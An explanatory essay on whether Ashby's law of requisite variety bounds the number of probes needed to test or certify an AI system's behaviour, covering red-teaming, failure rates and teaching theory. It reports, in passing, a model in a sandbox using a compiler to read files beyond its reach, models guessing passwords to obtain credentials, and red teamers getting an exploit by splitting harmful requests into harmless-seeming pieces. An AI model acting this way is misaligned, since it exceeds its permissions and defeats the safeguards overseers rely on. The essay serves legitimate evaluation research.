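# Requisite variety and the number of tests needed to cover an AI system's behaviour

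## What it would mean to cover an AI system's behaviour

The law of requisite variety is a principle of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published it in the 1950s. As Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* summarises it, a controller can control a thing only to the extent that the controller has enough internal variety to represent that thing. Whether this means that no practical set of tests could cover an AI system's behaviour depends on what one counts and on what "cover" means. Some people infer that it does, because an AI system can receive an astronomical number of different inputs and a tester can try only a few of them.

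### Language models and how people test them

Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable. A language model takes in one sequence of tokens and returns another. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Language model use is also priced by the token. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The input, or prompt, contains the user's message and often other text, such as the developer's instructions, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and web search results.

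The model produces a response one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it normally picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The response is therefore a sample, and the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the report on the models' tests that was published with them, describes an evaluation by an outside partner. The partner confined the model to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but let it send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files that it should not have been able to reach. If the partner had stopped after a hundred trials, it would most likely have missed this behaviour.

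A probe is one input, or one scripted interaction, used to judge a system's behaviour. A test suite is a set of probes fixed in advance. In a red-team campaign, people or programs search for failures and choose each probe in light of earlier answers. The term "red team" comes from military war games by way of computer security. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical exercise in which testers are told what the model must not do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy as they go, until it does it or they run out of time. Usage is looser in practice. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), for instance, uses "red teaming" to cover jailbreaking, adversarial testing and related approaches.

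OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both a test suite and a red-team campaign. The test suite is a fixed set of hostile prompts that other models wrote to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. The red-team campaign uses automated attackers that read the model's answers and adjust over several turns. Its scoring is strict, because with a budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n.

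A person, a rule or another model also has to judge whether a response counts as a failure, and the result depends heavily on how strict that judge is. On one set of harmful requests, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for injecting a drug and then described how to make an injection safer. Many responses of this type discouraged drug use, but Anthropic counted them as failures for the procedural detail because it had made the grading deliberately conservative. A more lenient judge would have passed many of the same responses. As Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, the scoring rule defines the event that the tester counts, and so it helps to set the failure rate. A system's failure set, meaning all the inputs on which it behaves unacceptably, also depends on the judge.

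### Counting inputs, responses and distinctions

Ashby called the size of a set of possibilities its variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Variety* quotes his 1956 definition, in which the variety of a set is either the number of distinct elements in it or the base-2 logarithm of that number, measured in bits. A set of 64 distinct elements has a variety of 64, or 6 bits.

Variety is defined relative to an observer. *Quantity of Variety*, a set of notes on Ashby's book, gives the example of a two-armed semaphore. Each arm can take eight positions, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. An observer too far away to tell the left arm from the right cannot distinguish "left up, right down" from "left down, right up", so for that observer the same semaphore has a variety of 36.

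"The variety of a language model" could mean the number of distinct inputs, the number of distinct responses, or the number of distinctions that matter for safety. These numbers can differ greatly, so the phrase does not yet refer to a definite quantity.

The number of inputs is the one that produces the frightening figures. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and consider only prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long, about the length of a short paragraph. Each of the 100 positions can hold any of the 100,000 tokens, so the number of prompts is

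100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500,

or about 1,661 bits. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but removing the gibberish does not help much. If only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10^100 prompts would remain. A machine that ran a trillion probes a second for ten billion years would get through roughly 3 × 10^29. Real prompts can also be far longer than 100 tokens.

The sets of probes people actually use are tiny by comparison. AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, the number Kaur uses. In 2022 Anthropic released a dataset of crowdworkers' attacks on its early models, and Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) put its size at 38,961 in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. That is about 75 times as many as AdvBench, but still practically zero as a share of 10^500.

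Evaluations in 2026 are richer, though not larger on anything like that scale. For the broadest behavioural test in the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigation sessions from a list of about 2,100 scenarios, most of them handwritten. In each session, an investigator model set up a simulated situation and probed the model under study. The investigator could rewind and start again, so one session might contain dozens of conversations. A separate judge model then scored the transcript on several dozen dimensions. Other suites in the same card are much smaller. A new one on influence operations has 160 conversations, 10 for each of 16 scenarios. Two of the outside red teams sent over 6,500 and over 6,700 requests respectively. OpenAI's largest reported exercise for GPT-6 Astra was a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. A serious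 evaluation today seems to involve between a few hundred and a few tens of thousands of probes.

The number of possible responses can differ from the number of possible inputs. A response of 100 tokens also has 10^500 possible forms, but a filter that labels each prompt "allowed" or "blocked" has as many inputs as a language model and only two responses. A story-writing program with a single button has one input, yet it may never produce the same story twice.

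Most differences between responses don't matter for safety. To a tester, ten thousand differently worded refusals of the same request are one behaviour. The coarsest scheme has a variety of two, or one bit. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes this scheme, in which a judge sorts every response into "benign" or "jailbreak" and the attack success rate is the share of probes that end in the second class. Testers often want a finer division. Anthropic's single-turn test of harmful requests spans 16 policy areas in seven languages, which makes 112 combinations, still few enough for a test suite to handle.

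The number of prompts, 10^500, still matters when a judge has only two verdicts. The judge divides the prompts into two groups, and we can't work out from the number of verdicts where the boundary runs. Failures might fill one recognisable region, such as all requests about a certain drug, or they might be scattered across prompts with nothing visible in common.

The second possibility is realistic. When Trajectory Labs, one of the outside red teams, tested Fable 5.1's safeguards, requests that stated a harmful objective failed. The team made some progress by splitting the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. It got a working exploit in four sessions, each time with help from a second, weaker model. Anthropic notes that its policy allows each of those requests on its own. A judge who looked at them one at a time would have found no violation, so the count depends partly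 on what is treated as one input.

### What a tester may want to claim

Suppose a tester runs a few thousand probes and no failure appears. People draw at least three different conclusions from such a result, often without saying which.

**No input fails.** This is the most ambitious claim. One counterexample refutes it, and no number of passed tests proves it unless the tester can also draw conclusions about the untried inputs. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) likewise criticises testing before deployment because red-teamers can miss a serious failure. From here on, certifying a system means ruling out every failure, given stated assumptions about what the system could be.

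The claim is even harder to establish when the system samples its responses at random, because a prompt that gets an acceptable response once may produce a failure the next time. Even trying all 10^500 prompts once would not be enough. The claim has to become something like "no input has more than a negligible chance of producing a failure".

For a whole language model, the claim is also false at present. Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of Anthropic's single-turn harmful requests without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and to 99.53% with the instructions from Anthropic's consumer app. Developers therefore make narrower claims. Anthropic reports only that its search found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, one that would be easy to find, easy to use and effective across many dangerous tasks, and it does not expect its safeguards to be perfectly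 robust. OpenAI revised its card six days after publication to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

Covering a model's behaviour could mean finding every kind of failure. A developer who wants to repair a model may care less about individual prompts than about kinds of failure, such as helping with fraud, inventing the contents of files, or deleting things without asking. There may be only dozens or hundreds of these. If every probe aimed at a kind of failure exposed it, the tester would need about one probe per kind, and the 10^500 figure would no longer affect the number of tests.

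Anthropic's experience with login screens comes close to this ideal case. Reviewers reading training records noticed that some computer-use exercises rewarded destructive shortcuts. In some of these, the model faced a login screen without a password and learned to guess common ones. Anthropic then built a test around that situation. Every production Claude model tested tried to obtain credentials in every task, so a single task would have been enough to reveal the behaviour once someone had thought of the login screen.

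It is hard to think of every kind of behaviour to test. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators can investigate only the dangers they know to look for, and that a model trained on very different data from a human's may have abilities nobody has listed. Running more tests does not necessarily cover more kinds of behaviour. Feffer and colleagues found that in some campaigns, testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Anthropic acknowledges of its own 4,100 sessions that "full coverage is impossible", and lists very long tasks, groups of models working together and languages other than English among the blind spots.

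**Failures are rarer than a stated rate.** Safety requirements in other industries usually take this form, which allows some failures. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests that society could set such limits for AI, for example as a maximum number of adverse events of a given size per year.

A claim about a rate has to specify a distribution, meaning how often each input occurs. OpenAI built one of its main safety benchmarks from cases that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the benchmark's error rates do not represent average use. The simulation on 54,000 Codex tasks is closer to a sample of real work, though only of work inside OpenAI. A tester who reports that "2% of attacks succeeded" without saying which attacks were used and how they were chosen has not made a claim of this type. *Comparison requires valid measurement* treats an attack success rate as an estimate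 of a precisely defined quantity, and argues that comparisons between such rates often fail to support conclusions about which system is safer.

For a given distribution of inputs, the number of probes needed depends on how small a rate the tester wants to establish, not on the size of the input space. Kaur calculates that a benchmark as large as AdvBench is adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. When Anthropic's staff discussed the gaps in their audit, they likewise concluded that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of investigations could characterise them well. They regard this limit as inherent in behavioural testing.

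The three claims therefore require very different numbers of probes, and only the claim that no input fails ties that number to the 10^500 in any obvious way. Ashby stated his law for regulators that face disturbances, not testers who face machines. Using it to set the size of a test suite first requires settling whether the number of probes must grow with the number of things the system can do.

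## What the law of requisite variety proves

Ashby proved his law in his 1956 textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, by studying a two-player game that uses a table of letters. He returned to regulators only after the proof. A regulator, in his sense, is anything, such as a thermostat or an aircraft's autopilot, that keeps some important quantity within limits despite outside disturbances.

### A game on a table

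The players are D, for disturbance, and R, for regulator. D moves first by picking a row. R sees which row it is and then picks a column. The letter where the two cross is the outcome, and R wins if it is an a. Ashby's first table has three rows and three columns:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

If D picks row 1, R plays β and gets an a. R plays α against row 2 and γ against row 3, so R wins whatever D does. R could also force a b every time, or a c. If R loses column γ, row 3 offers only c and b, so D can win by picking it. If R has only column α, D's choice of row alone determines whether the outcome is b, a or c.

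When the game is applied to regulation, the rows of the table are disturbances and the columns are the regulator's possible responses. The table represents the part of the world that the regulator has to take as given, which determines the outcome of each response to each disturbance. In one of Ashby's exercises, a car's tail skids left or right and the driver turns the wheel left or right. A driver who could turn it only one way could correct only one of the two skids. In most real cases several outcomes are acceptable, and the regulator succeeds if it keeps the outcome among them.

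### Why R cannot get below r/c outcomes

The proof's one restriction is that no letter may appear twice in the same column. The table above satisfies it. If R sticks to one response, every change of disturbance therefore changes the outcome. Ashby imposed the restriction to exclude tables that make R's game too easy to be interesting.

In a table with r rows and c columns that meets the restriction, R chooses one response to each row, marking r cells in all. The goal is for these cells to contain as few different letters as possible. Each letter appears at most once in a column, so at most c of the marked cells can contain it. The marked cells must therefore contain at least r/c different letters, rounded up to a whole number. This is the law of requisite variety in its simplest form. With only one response available, R leaves as many outcomes as there are disturbances. Two responses can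 at best halve that number, and three can at best cut it to a third.

Ashby illustrates the proof with a table of nine rows and three columns, where R cannot get below 9/3 = 3 outcomes. The letter k appears in each of the first three rows, in a different column each time, so R can keep the outcome at k for those rows. By row 4, R has used the k in every column and must accept a new letter. The best possible play in this table leaves five outcomes, because row 4 contains only b, row 5 contains only c and q, and none of these letters appears anywhere else. The true minimum for a given table may therefore be well above the lower bound of r/c.

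### Bits, entropy and Shannon's tenth theorem

If we measure variety in bits, the division becomes a subtraction. Write V_D for the variety of the disturbances, V_R for that of the responses and V_O for that of the outcomes. Then

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R.

With 1,024 disturbances (10 bits) and 8 responses (3 bits), there are at least 128 different outcomes (7 bits). An extra bit of variety in the responses can remove at most one bit from the outcomes, which is why Ashby said that only variety can destroy variety.

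Ashby also proved a second version, to show that the law is more than a trivial result of setting the outcomes out in a table. It covers disturbances that fluctuate incessantly over time, and it replaces counting with entropy, a measure of uncertainty from the mathematician Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The entropy of n equally likely possibilities is log₂ n bits, the same as their variety, and it is lower if some are likelier than others. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome, and let H(R|D) be the uncertainty about the response that remains once the disturbance is known. The restriction on columns turns into the condition that, for a known response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). It follows that

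H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

The equality holds because both sides are the joint uncertainty of D and R. The last step holds because knowing the response can only reduce the average uncertainty about the outcome. Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

*Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that the bracketed term is the mutual information between the regulator and the disturbance, which measures in bits how much the response depends on the disturbance. Varied responses therefore help only to the extent that they are tied to the disturbances. Suppose there are eight equally likely disturbances and R uses eight responses equally often. If R has a different response for each disturbance, the bracketed term is 3 bits and the outcome could be constant. If R picks at random, the term is zero and all 3 bits of disturbance reach the outcome. If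 R can narrow the choice to two responses but must then pick between them at random, at least 1 bit reaches the outcome. *The Law of Requisite Knowledge*, a page on cybernetician Arvid Aulin's extension of the law, treats H(R|D) as a measure of the regulator's ignorance.

In *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958, reprinted 1991), Ashby writes that he found the law first, while working on regulation in biology, and only later saw its connection with a theorem of Shannon's about noise. This is the tenth theorem in Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Shannon imagines a source that sends 1,000 binary digits a second over a line where noise flips one digit in a hundred. An observer who can see both what went in and what came out reports the errors to the receiver over a separate "correction channel". There are about ten errors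 a second, but ten bits a second would not be enough to correct them, because the receiver doesn't know where they are. The receiver's remaining uncertainty about each digit is

−(0.99 log₂ 0.99 + 0.01 log₂ 0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits,

or 81 bits a second. Shannon proved that a correction channel with this capacity can remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, and that a smaller one cannot.

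Ashby treats the disturbance as noise and the regulator, R, as the correction channel. The "message" to be preserved is then a constant, such as a steady temperature. He concludes that R's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of his exercises, a ship's bridge can signal one of nine engine speeds every five seconds and set the wheel to one of fifty positions every second, which comes to about 6.3 bits a second. Experience shows that these controls are normally sufficient, so this rate is an estimated upper limit on the disturbances, such as gusts, traffic and shoals, that normally threaten the ship.

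*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls the law a restatement of Shannon's theorem. That seems slightly too strong, because the theorem includes both an impossibility result and a guarantee of success, and only the impossibility result applies to every table of disturbances and responses. Someone who knows that a binary digit is wrong can always correct it, since a wrong 0 must be a 1, but a regulator may know exactly which disturbance has occurred and still have no response that helps.

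### The condition that popular versions leave out

A ship's weight absorbs many small waves without anyone touching the wheel. In Ashby's table, the same letter then appears in many rows of one column. The proof assumes that no letter repeats within a column, so in this case R may be able to reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c.

Ashby dealt with this case shortly after the main proof. Suppose a letter can appear up to k times in a column. It can then appear up to ck times in the whole table, and the same counting argument shows that R is left with at least

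r/(ck)

outcomes. In bits, V_O ≥ V_D − V_R − log₂ k. The extra term can make an enormous difference. With 1,000 disturbances and 10 responses, R must accept at least 100 outcomes if k = 1 and at least 10 if k = 10. If k = 100, the minimum is one, and the law no longer rules out perfect regulation.

In another of Ashby's exercises, a butler is expecting one of three guests. Mr A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs B only gin or brandy, and Mr C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. Sherry suits both Mr A and Mr C, and gin suits Mrs B, so two drinks are enough for three possible guests. The whisky adds to the butler's variety, but none of the guests drinks it.

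Principia Cybernetica Web calls the extra term buffering. It warns that the law is often cited as requiring the controller's variety to at least equal that of the disturbances, which does not hold in general. Its counterexample is a bacterium that looks for food and avoids poisons. The bacterium has only two actions, moving at random faster or slower, yet it copes with many kinds of danger and opportunity.

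The unqualified version also appears in technical work on AI. *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (Cody, Shadab and colleagues, 2022) sets the minimum variety of outcomes equal to the variety of the environment's inputs minus that of the regulator's outputs, or to zero if the difference is negative. For 1,000 equally likely disturbances and 10 equally likely responses, this formula gives the equivalent of 100 outcomes for any table. That minimum is correct for k = 1, although R may not be able to reach it in a given table, but it is a hundred times too high for k = 100. According to an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Variety, Constraint, and the Law of Requisite Variety* (1968), many later references to the law distort it or have little to do with what Ashby wrote.

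Even k can be the wrong number for working out how many responses a regulator needs. For example, R might face 1,000 locks, each of which opens only with its own key. The disturbance is the lock presented, the response is a key, and the only outcomes are "open" and "shut". "Shut" appears 999 times in every column, so k = 999 and the bound r/(ck) is almost useless. But R needs 1,000 keys to open them all. The useful number is how often an *acceptable* outcome can appear in a column. If that number is at most m, then c responses can handle at most cm disturbances, so R needs at least r/m responses. For the locks, m = 1, which gives 1,000 keys. With master keys that each opened 100 locks, m would be 100 and ten keys might be enough.

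The simple form of the law still holds if this condition is built into the count of disturbances. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) defines the environment as the set of states that require distinct responses from the system. If ten master keys each open their own hundred locks, the thousand locks count as ten disturbances, and the rule that a regulator needs as many responses as there are disturbances is correct again. Counting disturbances this way requires already knowing which of them can share a response, so the 10^500 possible prompts of a language model, for instance, are not yet a value for V_D. *What is a Systems Approach?* remarks that the law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted, and that real applications are valid only if the assumption behind the count holds.

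### Whether the law is a tautology

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, argues that the law does not apply generally and is only a "limited tautology". In Dewhurst's view, people who treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of phenomena that contradict it, and engineers who do so may overlook good controller designs. Dewhurst accepts matching variety with variety as one strategy that may suit some control problems.

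Ashby wrote that the law of requisite variety does not depend on experiment, because it describes which arrangements of a rectangular table are possible. He compared it to the fact that four objects can form a square and three cannot. No new device or material could overturn the law, and experiments can only supply the tables to which it applies.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which tables describe real systems. Dewhurst's objection is sound against the version of the law that omits repetition, which the bacterium and the butler both contradict, but neither example contradicts the version with k. Ashby also discussed purely passive defences such as a tortoise's shell, which reduces many kinds of blows and bites to the same negligible disturbance of the tissue inside. An engineer who thought that every disturbance needed its own countermeasure would never think of the shell, which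 seems to be the kind of missed option that worries Dewhurst. However, the version with k gives no useful number until someone has determined empirically how often outcomes repeat in the particular system.

### The variety a system has and the variety it uses

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam stress that a system may be able to respond differently to every condition and still choose the wrong responses. Comparing a system's variety with its environment's can therefore prove that regulation is impossible, but not that the system regulates well. How the variety is organised also matters. An army of ants may have more variety in its small movements than its environment has, yet be unable to move a large object unless the ants coordinate.

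*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to the fear that people will lose control because of AI. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control to AI systems far short of superintelligence. The paper treats requisite variety as one of four requirements for control. The others are the ability to set and revise goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, and sufficient agreement between the goals of a system's parts.

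Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do in operation. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if it is configured never to run at full power, its effective variety is smaller than its intrinsic variety. A general may have enough troops and guns to meet an attack but be unable to move them to the right place in time. Chin and colleagues hold that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. This fits the mathematics, because a column that R never plays cannot reduce the number of outcomes, and the entropy H(R) depends on how often R makes each response.

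The distinction matters for human oversight. Chin and colleagues describe a person who oversees an assembly process that is too complex for them, can't decide what to do, and so does nothing. This person might have the authority and a button to stop the line, but a button they never press adds nothing to their effective variety. Variety also trades off against alignment, by which Chin and colleagues mean agreement between goals. A company that gives its drivers strict rules makes them less likely to work against its aims, but also less able to deal with a closed road.

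Some examples stretch the concept of variety. One describes a heater that is too weak for a blizzard as lacking variety, but in Ashby's sense variety is the number of distinct responses. A heater with 1,000 settings, all of them too low, has plenty of variety. The room still stays cold because the blizzard's row of the table contains no acceptable outcome.

Chin and colleagues also write that a system's effective variety "must meet the variety of the environment", and include no term for repetition. They add that in practice no system has enough variety to counter everything its environment might do, so absolute control is impossible. Read literally, this would mean that most successful regulators, including the bacterium, lack requisite variety. Their example of a shepherd suggests a milder reading. The shepherd and a dog control the flock as a whole without controlling each sheep. They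 need a response for each direction the flock might stray, and there are far fewer such directions than possible arrangements of the sheep in the field.

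## From regulation to testing: how many probes are needed

People often infer that a tester needs N probes for a system that can behave in N different ways, because a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls. By that reasoning, testing a language model with 10^500 possible prompts would be hopeless.

The middle step is common in print. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) states that the controller of something with ten states must be able to respond appropriately to each of them, and that a robot that handles four types of screw needs more variety if it has to manage six. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from Ashby's Law* (2020), a blog post for software engineers, states that the controller's state space must be at least as large as that of the system it controls. The bacterium and butler examples show that this requirement is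 too strong. Even if it were true, it would apply only to a controller's responses, and the last step of the inference replaces those with a tester's probes, which needs a separate argument.

People who apply Ashby's law of requisite variety to testing or oversight tend not to calculate how much is needed. EvilTester's *What does it take to find bugs?* (2020) quotes Ashby's line that only variety can destroy variety as a reason to vary the data and paths used in a software test. It gives rules of thumb for how much variation is enough, such as stopping when time runs out or when the tester has stopped learning anything.

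Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, come closer to a formula. They write about companies whose AI agents, programs that plan and act with little supervision, face inputs that "no test suite enumerates". They require the variety of the human supervisors, multiplied by a factor for their tools, to at least equal the peak variety of the agents' behaviour. This condition concerns how much the supervisors can handle, not how many probes a tester should run, and they concede that the variety of agents' behaviour is hard to estimate in production. None of these works derives a number of probes from the law.

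### Who the regulator is

Ashby's regulator has to act on the system. A tester who runs a probe and records the result hasn't changed the system, however precise the measurement. The developer acts on it by retraining the model, putting a filter in front of it or deciding not to release it.

There are still at least three ways to fit testing into Ashby's game. Casting the tester as the regulator, R, with the system's behaviours as the rows of the table and the probes as the columns, gets the order of play wrong. In Ashby's game the disturbance moves first and R answers it, whereas in a test the tester moves first and the system answers. A probe also doesn't cancel the behaviour it brings out. If a model explains during a test how to make a poison, it will probably explain it again the next day unless someone intervenes. The tester isn't holding any outcome steady, so the law, which limits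 how well a regulator can do that, doesn't apply.

It is more natural to cast the developer as R and to treat the test results as the channel through which the developer learns what is wrong. The disturbance is the fault that the model happens to have, and the response is a repair. Ashby's conclusion that a regulator can do no better than its channel of communication now has a definite meaning. A run of n pass/fail results can come out in at most 2^n ways, so the developer can use it to choose between at most 2^n repairs. If there are M possible faults and no two of them share a repair, then 2^n must be at least M, which means that

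n ≥ log₂ M.

This lower bound on the number of probes is surprisingly small. If there are 10^500 possible faults, the bound is 1,661 pass-or-fail probes. Scoring each probe from 1 to 5 instead gives up to 2.32 bits per probe, which lowers the bound to 716. A developer who only has to decide whether to release the model is choosing between two responses, so the bound is one probe.

Having enough bits doesn't guarantee that they are useful. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) treats an AI judge as the sensing half of a regulator when a system acts on its reports. In one experiment, two language models answered instructions containing constraints that a program could check. A judge model then reported defects, and each model revised its own answers. The original answers met 84% of the constraints. After revision, they met 70% when the judge had seen only the answers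 and not the instructions, 87% when the models were told to revise without a report, and 90% when the models received an exact list of the unmet constraints.

The uninformed judge reported plenty of defects, reaching the limit of 12 on 397 of 1,080 answers. Its reports varied widely. The entropy version of the law requires that variety to depend on what was actually wrong, and too little of it did. Kumar and colleagues conclude that channel capacity is necessary but far from sufficient. They also report that most of their quantitative predictions from cybernetic theory failed, so the theory seems more useful for suggesting what to measure than for predicting the results.

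The remaining option is to treat the red team as a stand-in for the disturbances the system will encounter in use. This fits the term's origin in war games, where, as CSET notes, the red team plays the enemy. The system's safeguards are then R, and the law might help us work out how many different responses they need, but we can't use it to work out how many attacks the red team has to try.

Surfing Complexity illustrates the gap with a hand balancing a pendulum. The hand can move only forward and back, so the pendulum falls when it tips to the side. The law explains the fall, but a tester who pushed the pendulum forward and back a thousand times would find no fault, even though one sideways push would make it fall. The number of pushes needed depends on whether the tester thinks to push sideways.

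Only one of these three mappings, the one that treats test results as a channel, gives a lower bound on the number of probes. That bound grows with the logarithm of the number of possible faults.

### Why two outcomes make the law's bound trivial

A short derivation from the version of the law that allows for repetition shows that a safeguarded model does not need N distinct responses to N prompts. If it did, a tester would presumably have to check each one, and a defender of the popular inference could apply the law to the model instead of the tester.

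Take a table with N rows, one for each prompt, and c columns, one for each response that the safeguards can make. The judge marks every cell as either safe or unsafe. Each column has N cells and only two possible marks, so one of the marks must fill at least half of the column. This makes k, the number of repeats allowed in a column, at least N/2. There are r = N rows, so the law's minimum number of outcomes is

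r/(ck) ≤ N/(c × N/2) = 2/c.

The number of prompts, N, cancels out, so the result is the same for ten prompts as for 10^500. If the safeguards have one response, the law's minimum number of outcomes is at most two, and only two outcomes exist. If they have two or more responses, the minimum is at most one, which every table satisfies. For example, if a refusal always counts as safe, a filter that refuses everything handles every prompt with one response.

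A finer judge doesn't change much. With v possible verdicts, some verdict fills at least N/v cells of each column, and the law's minimum is at most v/c. The minimum could grow with N only if the number of outcomes did too, for instance because the judge treated every differently worded refusal as a separate outcome, which few testers would want.

The safeguards may still fail, because a prompt's row may contain no safe cell. When the only outcomes are safe and unsafe, the law does not determine whether the safeguards work.

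### The untested input

Useful bounds on the number of tests come from asking which failures are still possible after every test passes. For simplicity, suppose that the system always gives the same response to the same input and that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose also that the tester assumes nothing about the system, so any input might pass or fail independently of the others.

If each of the N inputs can pass or fail independently of the others, certifying that a system never fails takes all N probes. Suppose a tester tries all but one of the inputs and they all pass. The results would be the same whether the system never fails or fails only on the untested input. For prompts of 100 tokens, certification therefore takes 10^500 probes, so the popular inference gives the right number under this assumption. This argument doesn't use Ashby's law, but the channel bound happens to give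 the same number, because there are 2^N possible systems and log₂ 2^N = N.

Choosing the probes adaptively, as in a red-team campaign, doesn't lower this number. As long as every answer is a pass, the testers have nothing to react to, so against a safe system they follow a list of probes they could have written in advance.

The argument also doesn't require full independence. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1992) analyses a smaller collection of systems. In testing terms, it contains one system that passes on every input and, for each input, one system that fails only there. That makes N + 1 possible systems instead of 2^N. Each probe can rule out only one of the faulty systems, so the tester still needs all N probes.

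Goldman and Kearns point out that if the system that never fails is removed from this collection, a single well-chosen example is enough to identify any of the others, because each has its own failing input. The difficulty lies entirely in showing that a safe system is safe. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, whom EvilTester quotes, said that testing shows the presence of bugs and not their absence. That is true of this collection for any number of probes below N.

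### When a test suite certifies

Testers nearly always assume more than this. Their assumptions amount to a list of systems that the one being tested could still be. Each unsafe system on the list has a failure set, and a test suite certifies safety exactly when it includes at least one input from each failure set.

If the suite misses some failure set completely, the system with that failure set passes every probe, just as a safe one would. But if the suite includes at least one input from every failure set, each unsafe system on the list fails at least one probe, so passing every probe rules them all out. Mathematicians call such a suite a hitting set, and the size of the smallest one is the minimum number of probes that can certify the system.

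Goldman and Kearns reached an equivalent condition by studying teaching. Their teacher knows a rule that labels each item positive or negative, and shows labelled examples until that rule is the only one in a known collection that fits them all. The collection's teaching dimension is the number of examples needed to teach its hardest rule when the teacher chooses them as well as possible. If "positive" means "passes", certifying a system is the same as teaching the rule that everything passes. This never takes more probes than the teaching dimension, and may take far fewer if another rule is harder to teach.

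They also proved that finding the smallest set of examples is equivalent to a problem called minimum cover, in which each example "covers" the rules it eliminates. No known method solves every large case of that problem quickly. But always choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining rules produces a set that is larger than the smallest possible one by at most a logarithmic factor. A tester using this method would pick the probe that exposes the most unsafe systems still on the list.

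The same condition fits one of Ashby's tables if the rows are the unsafe systems on the list, not the behaviours of a single system. The columns are probes, and each cell shows whether that probe would expose that system. A regulator who could see the row would play one column that exposes it, while a tester can't see the row and so has to play every column in the suite. In both cases, each row needs at least one column that exposes it, so the counting rule for locks and keys carries over. If there are r unsafe systems on the list and no probe exposes more than m of them, the suite needs at least r/m probes. This is probably the closest testers can get to a law of requisite variety, but r is the number of suspected systems, not inputs.

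A vast number of inputs may need very few probes if the list of possible behaviours is short or regular enough. One collection that Goldman and Kearns study consists of boxes in a grid, where points inside the box have one label and points outside have the other. In a grid with d dimensions, 2 + 2d examples are always enough to identify the box: two opposite corners, and one point just beyond each of its 2d faces. Twenty-two examples therefore determine the labels of all 10^30 points in a ten-dimensional grid with 1,000 values along each dimension.

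### Certifying is different from identifying

A developer who wants to repair a system may need to know which inputs fail, not just whether any do. This means identifying the system from the list of M candidates. By the channel bound, that takes at least log₂ M pass/fail probes, because fewer could not produce a different record for each candidate. Goldman and Kearns's teaching dimension gives a second minimum for the worst case, because any set of probes that identifies a system could also be used to teach it.

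Identifying exactly when a system fails can take far more probes than certifying that it never fails. Servedio (2001), in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, studied rules built from yes/no features using only "and" and "or", with no "not". Some of these formulas take an exponential number of examples to teach, even when they are fairly short. Suppose such a formula describes when a system fails, with features such as "the request is in French" or "the user claims to be a doctor". Identifying the formula might then be impractical. But without "not", adding a feature can never turn a failure into a pass, so one probe can certify that the system never fails if it passes an input that has every feature.

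Realistic features often interfere with each other, and some can't occur together, so we shouldn't expect to certify a language model this way. But the example shows that, given the right assumption, a system can be easy to certify even if it is far too complicated to map.

### One thousand inputs

Suppose a language model is told never to reveal a password. It reads between 1 and 1,000 pages of unrelated text, and then a user asks for the password. Each page count gives one input, so the variety of the inputs is 1,000, or about 10 bits. How many probes would certify that the model never reveals the password?

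One tester may believe that extra text can only make things worse, so a model that fails after 300 pages will also fail after 301, 302 and so on. If so, a single probe with 1,000 pages is enough, because any model that fails at all will fail there.

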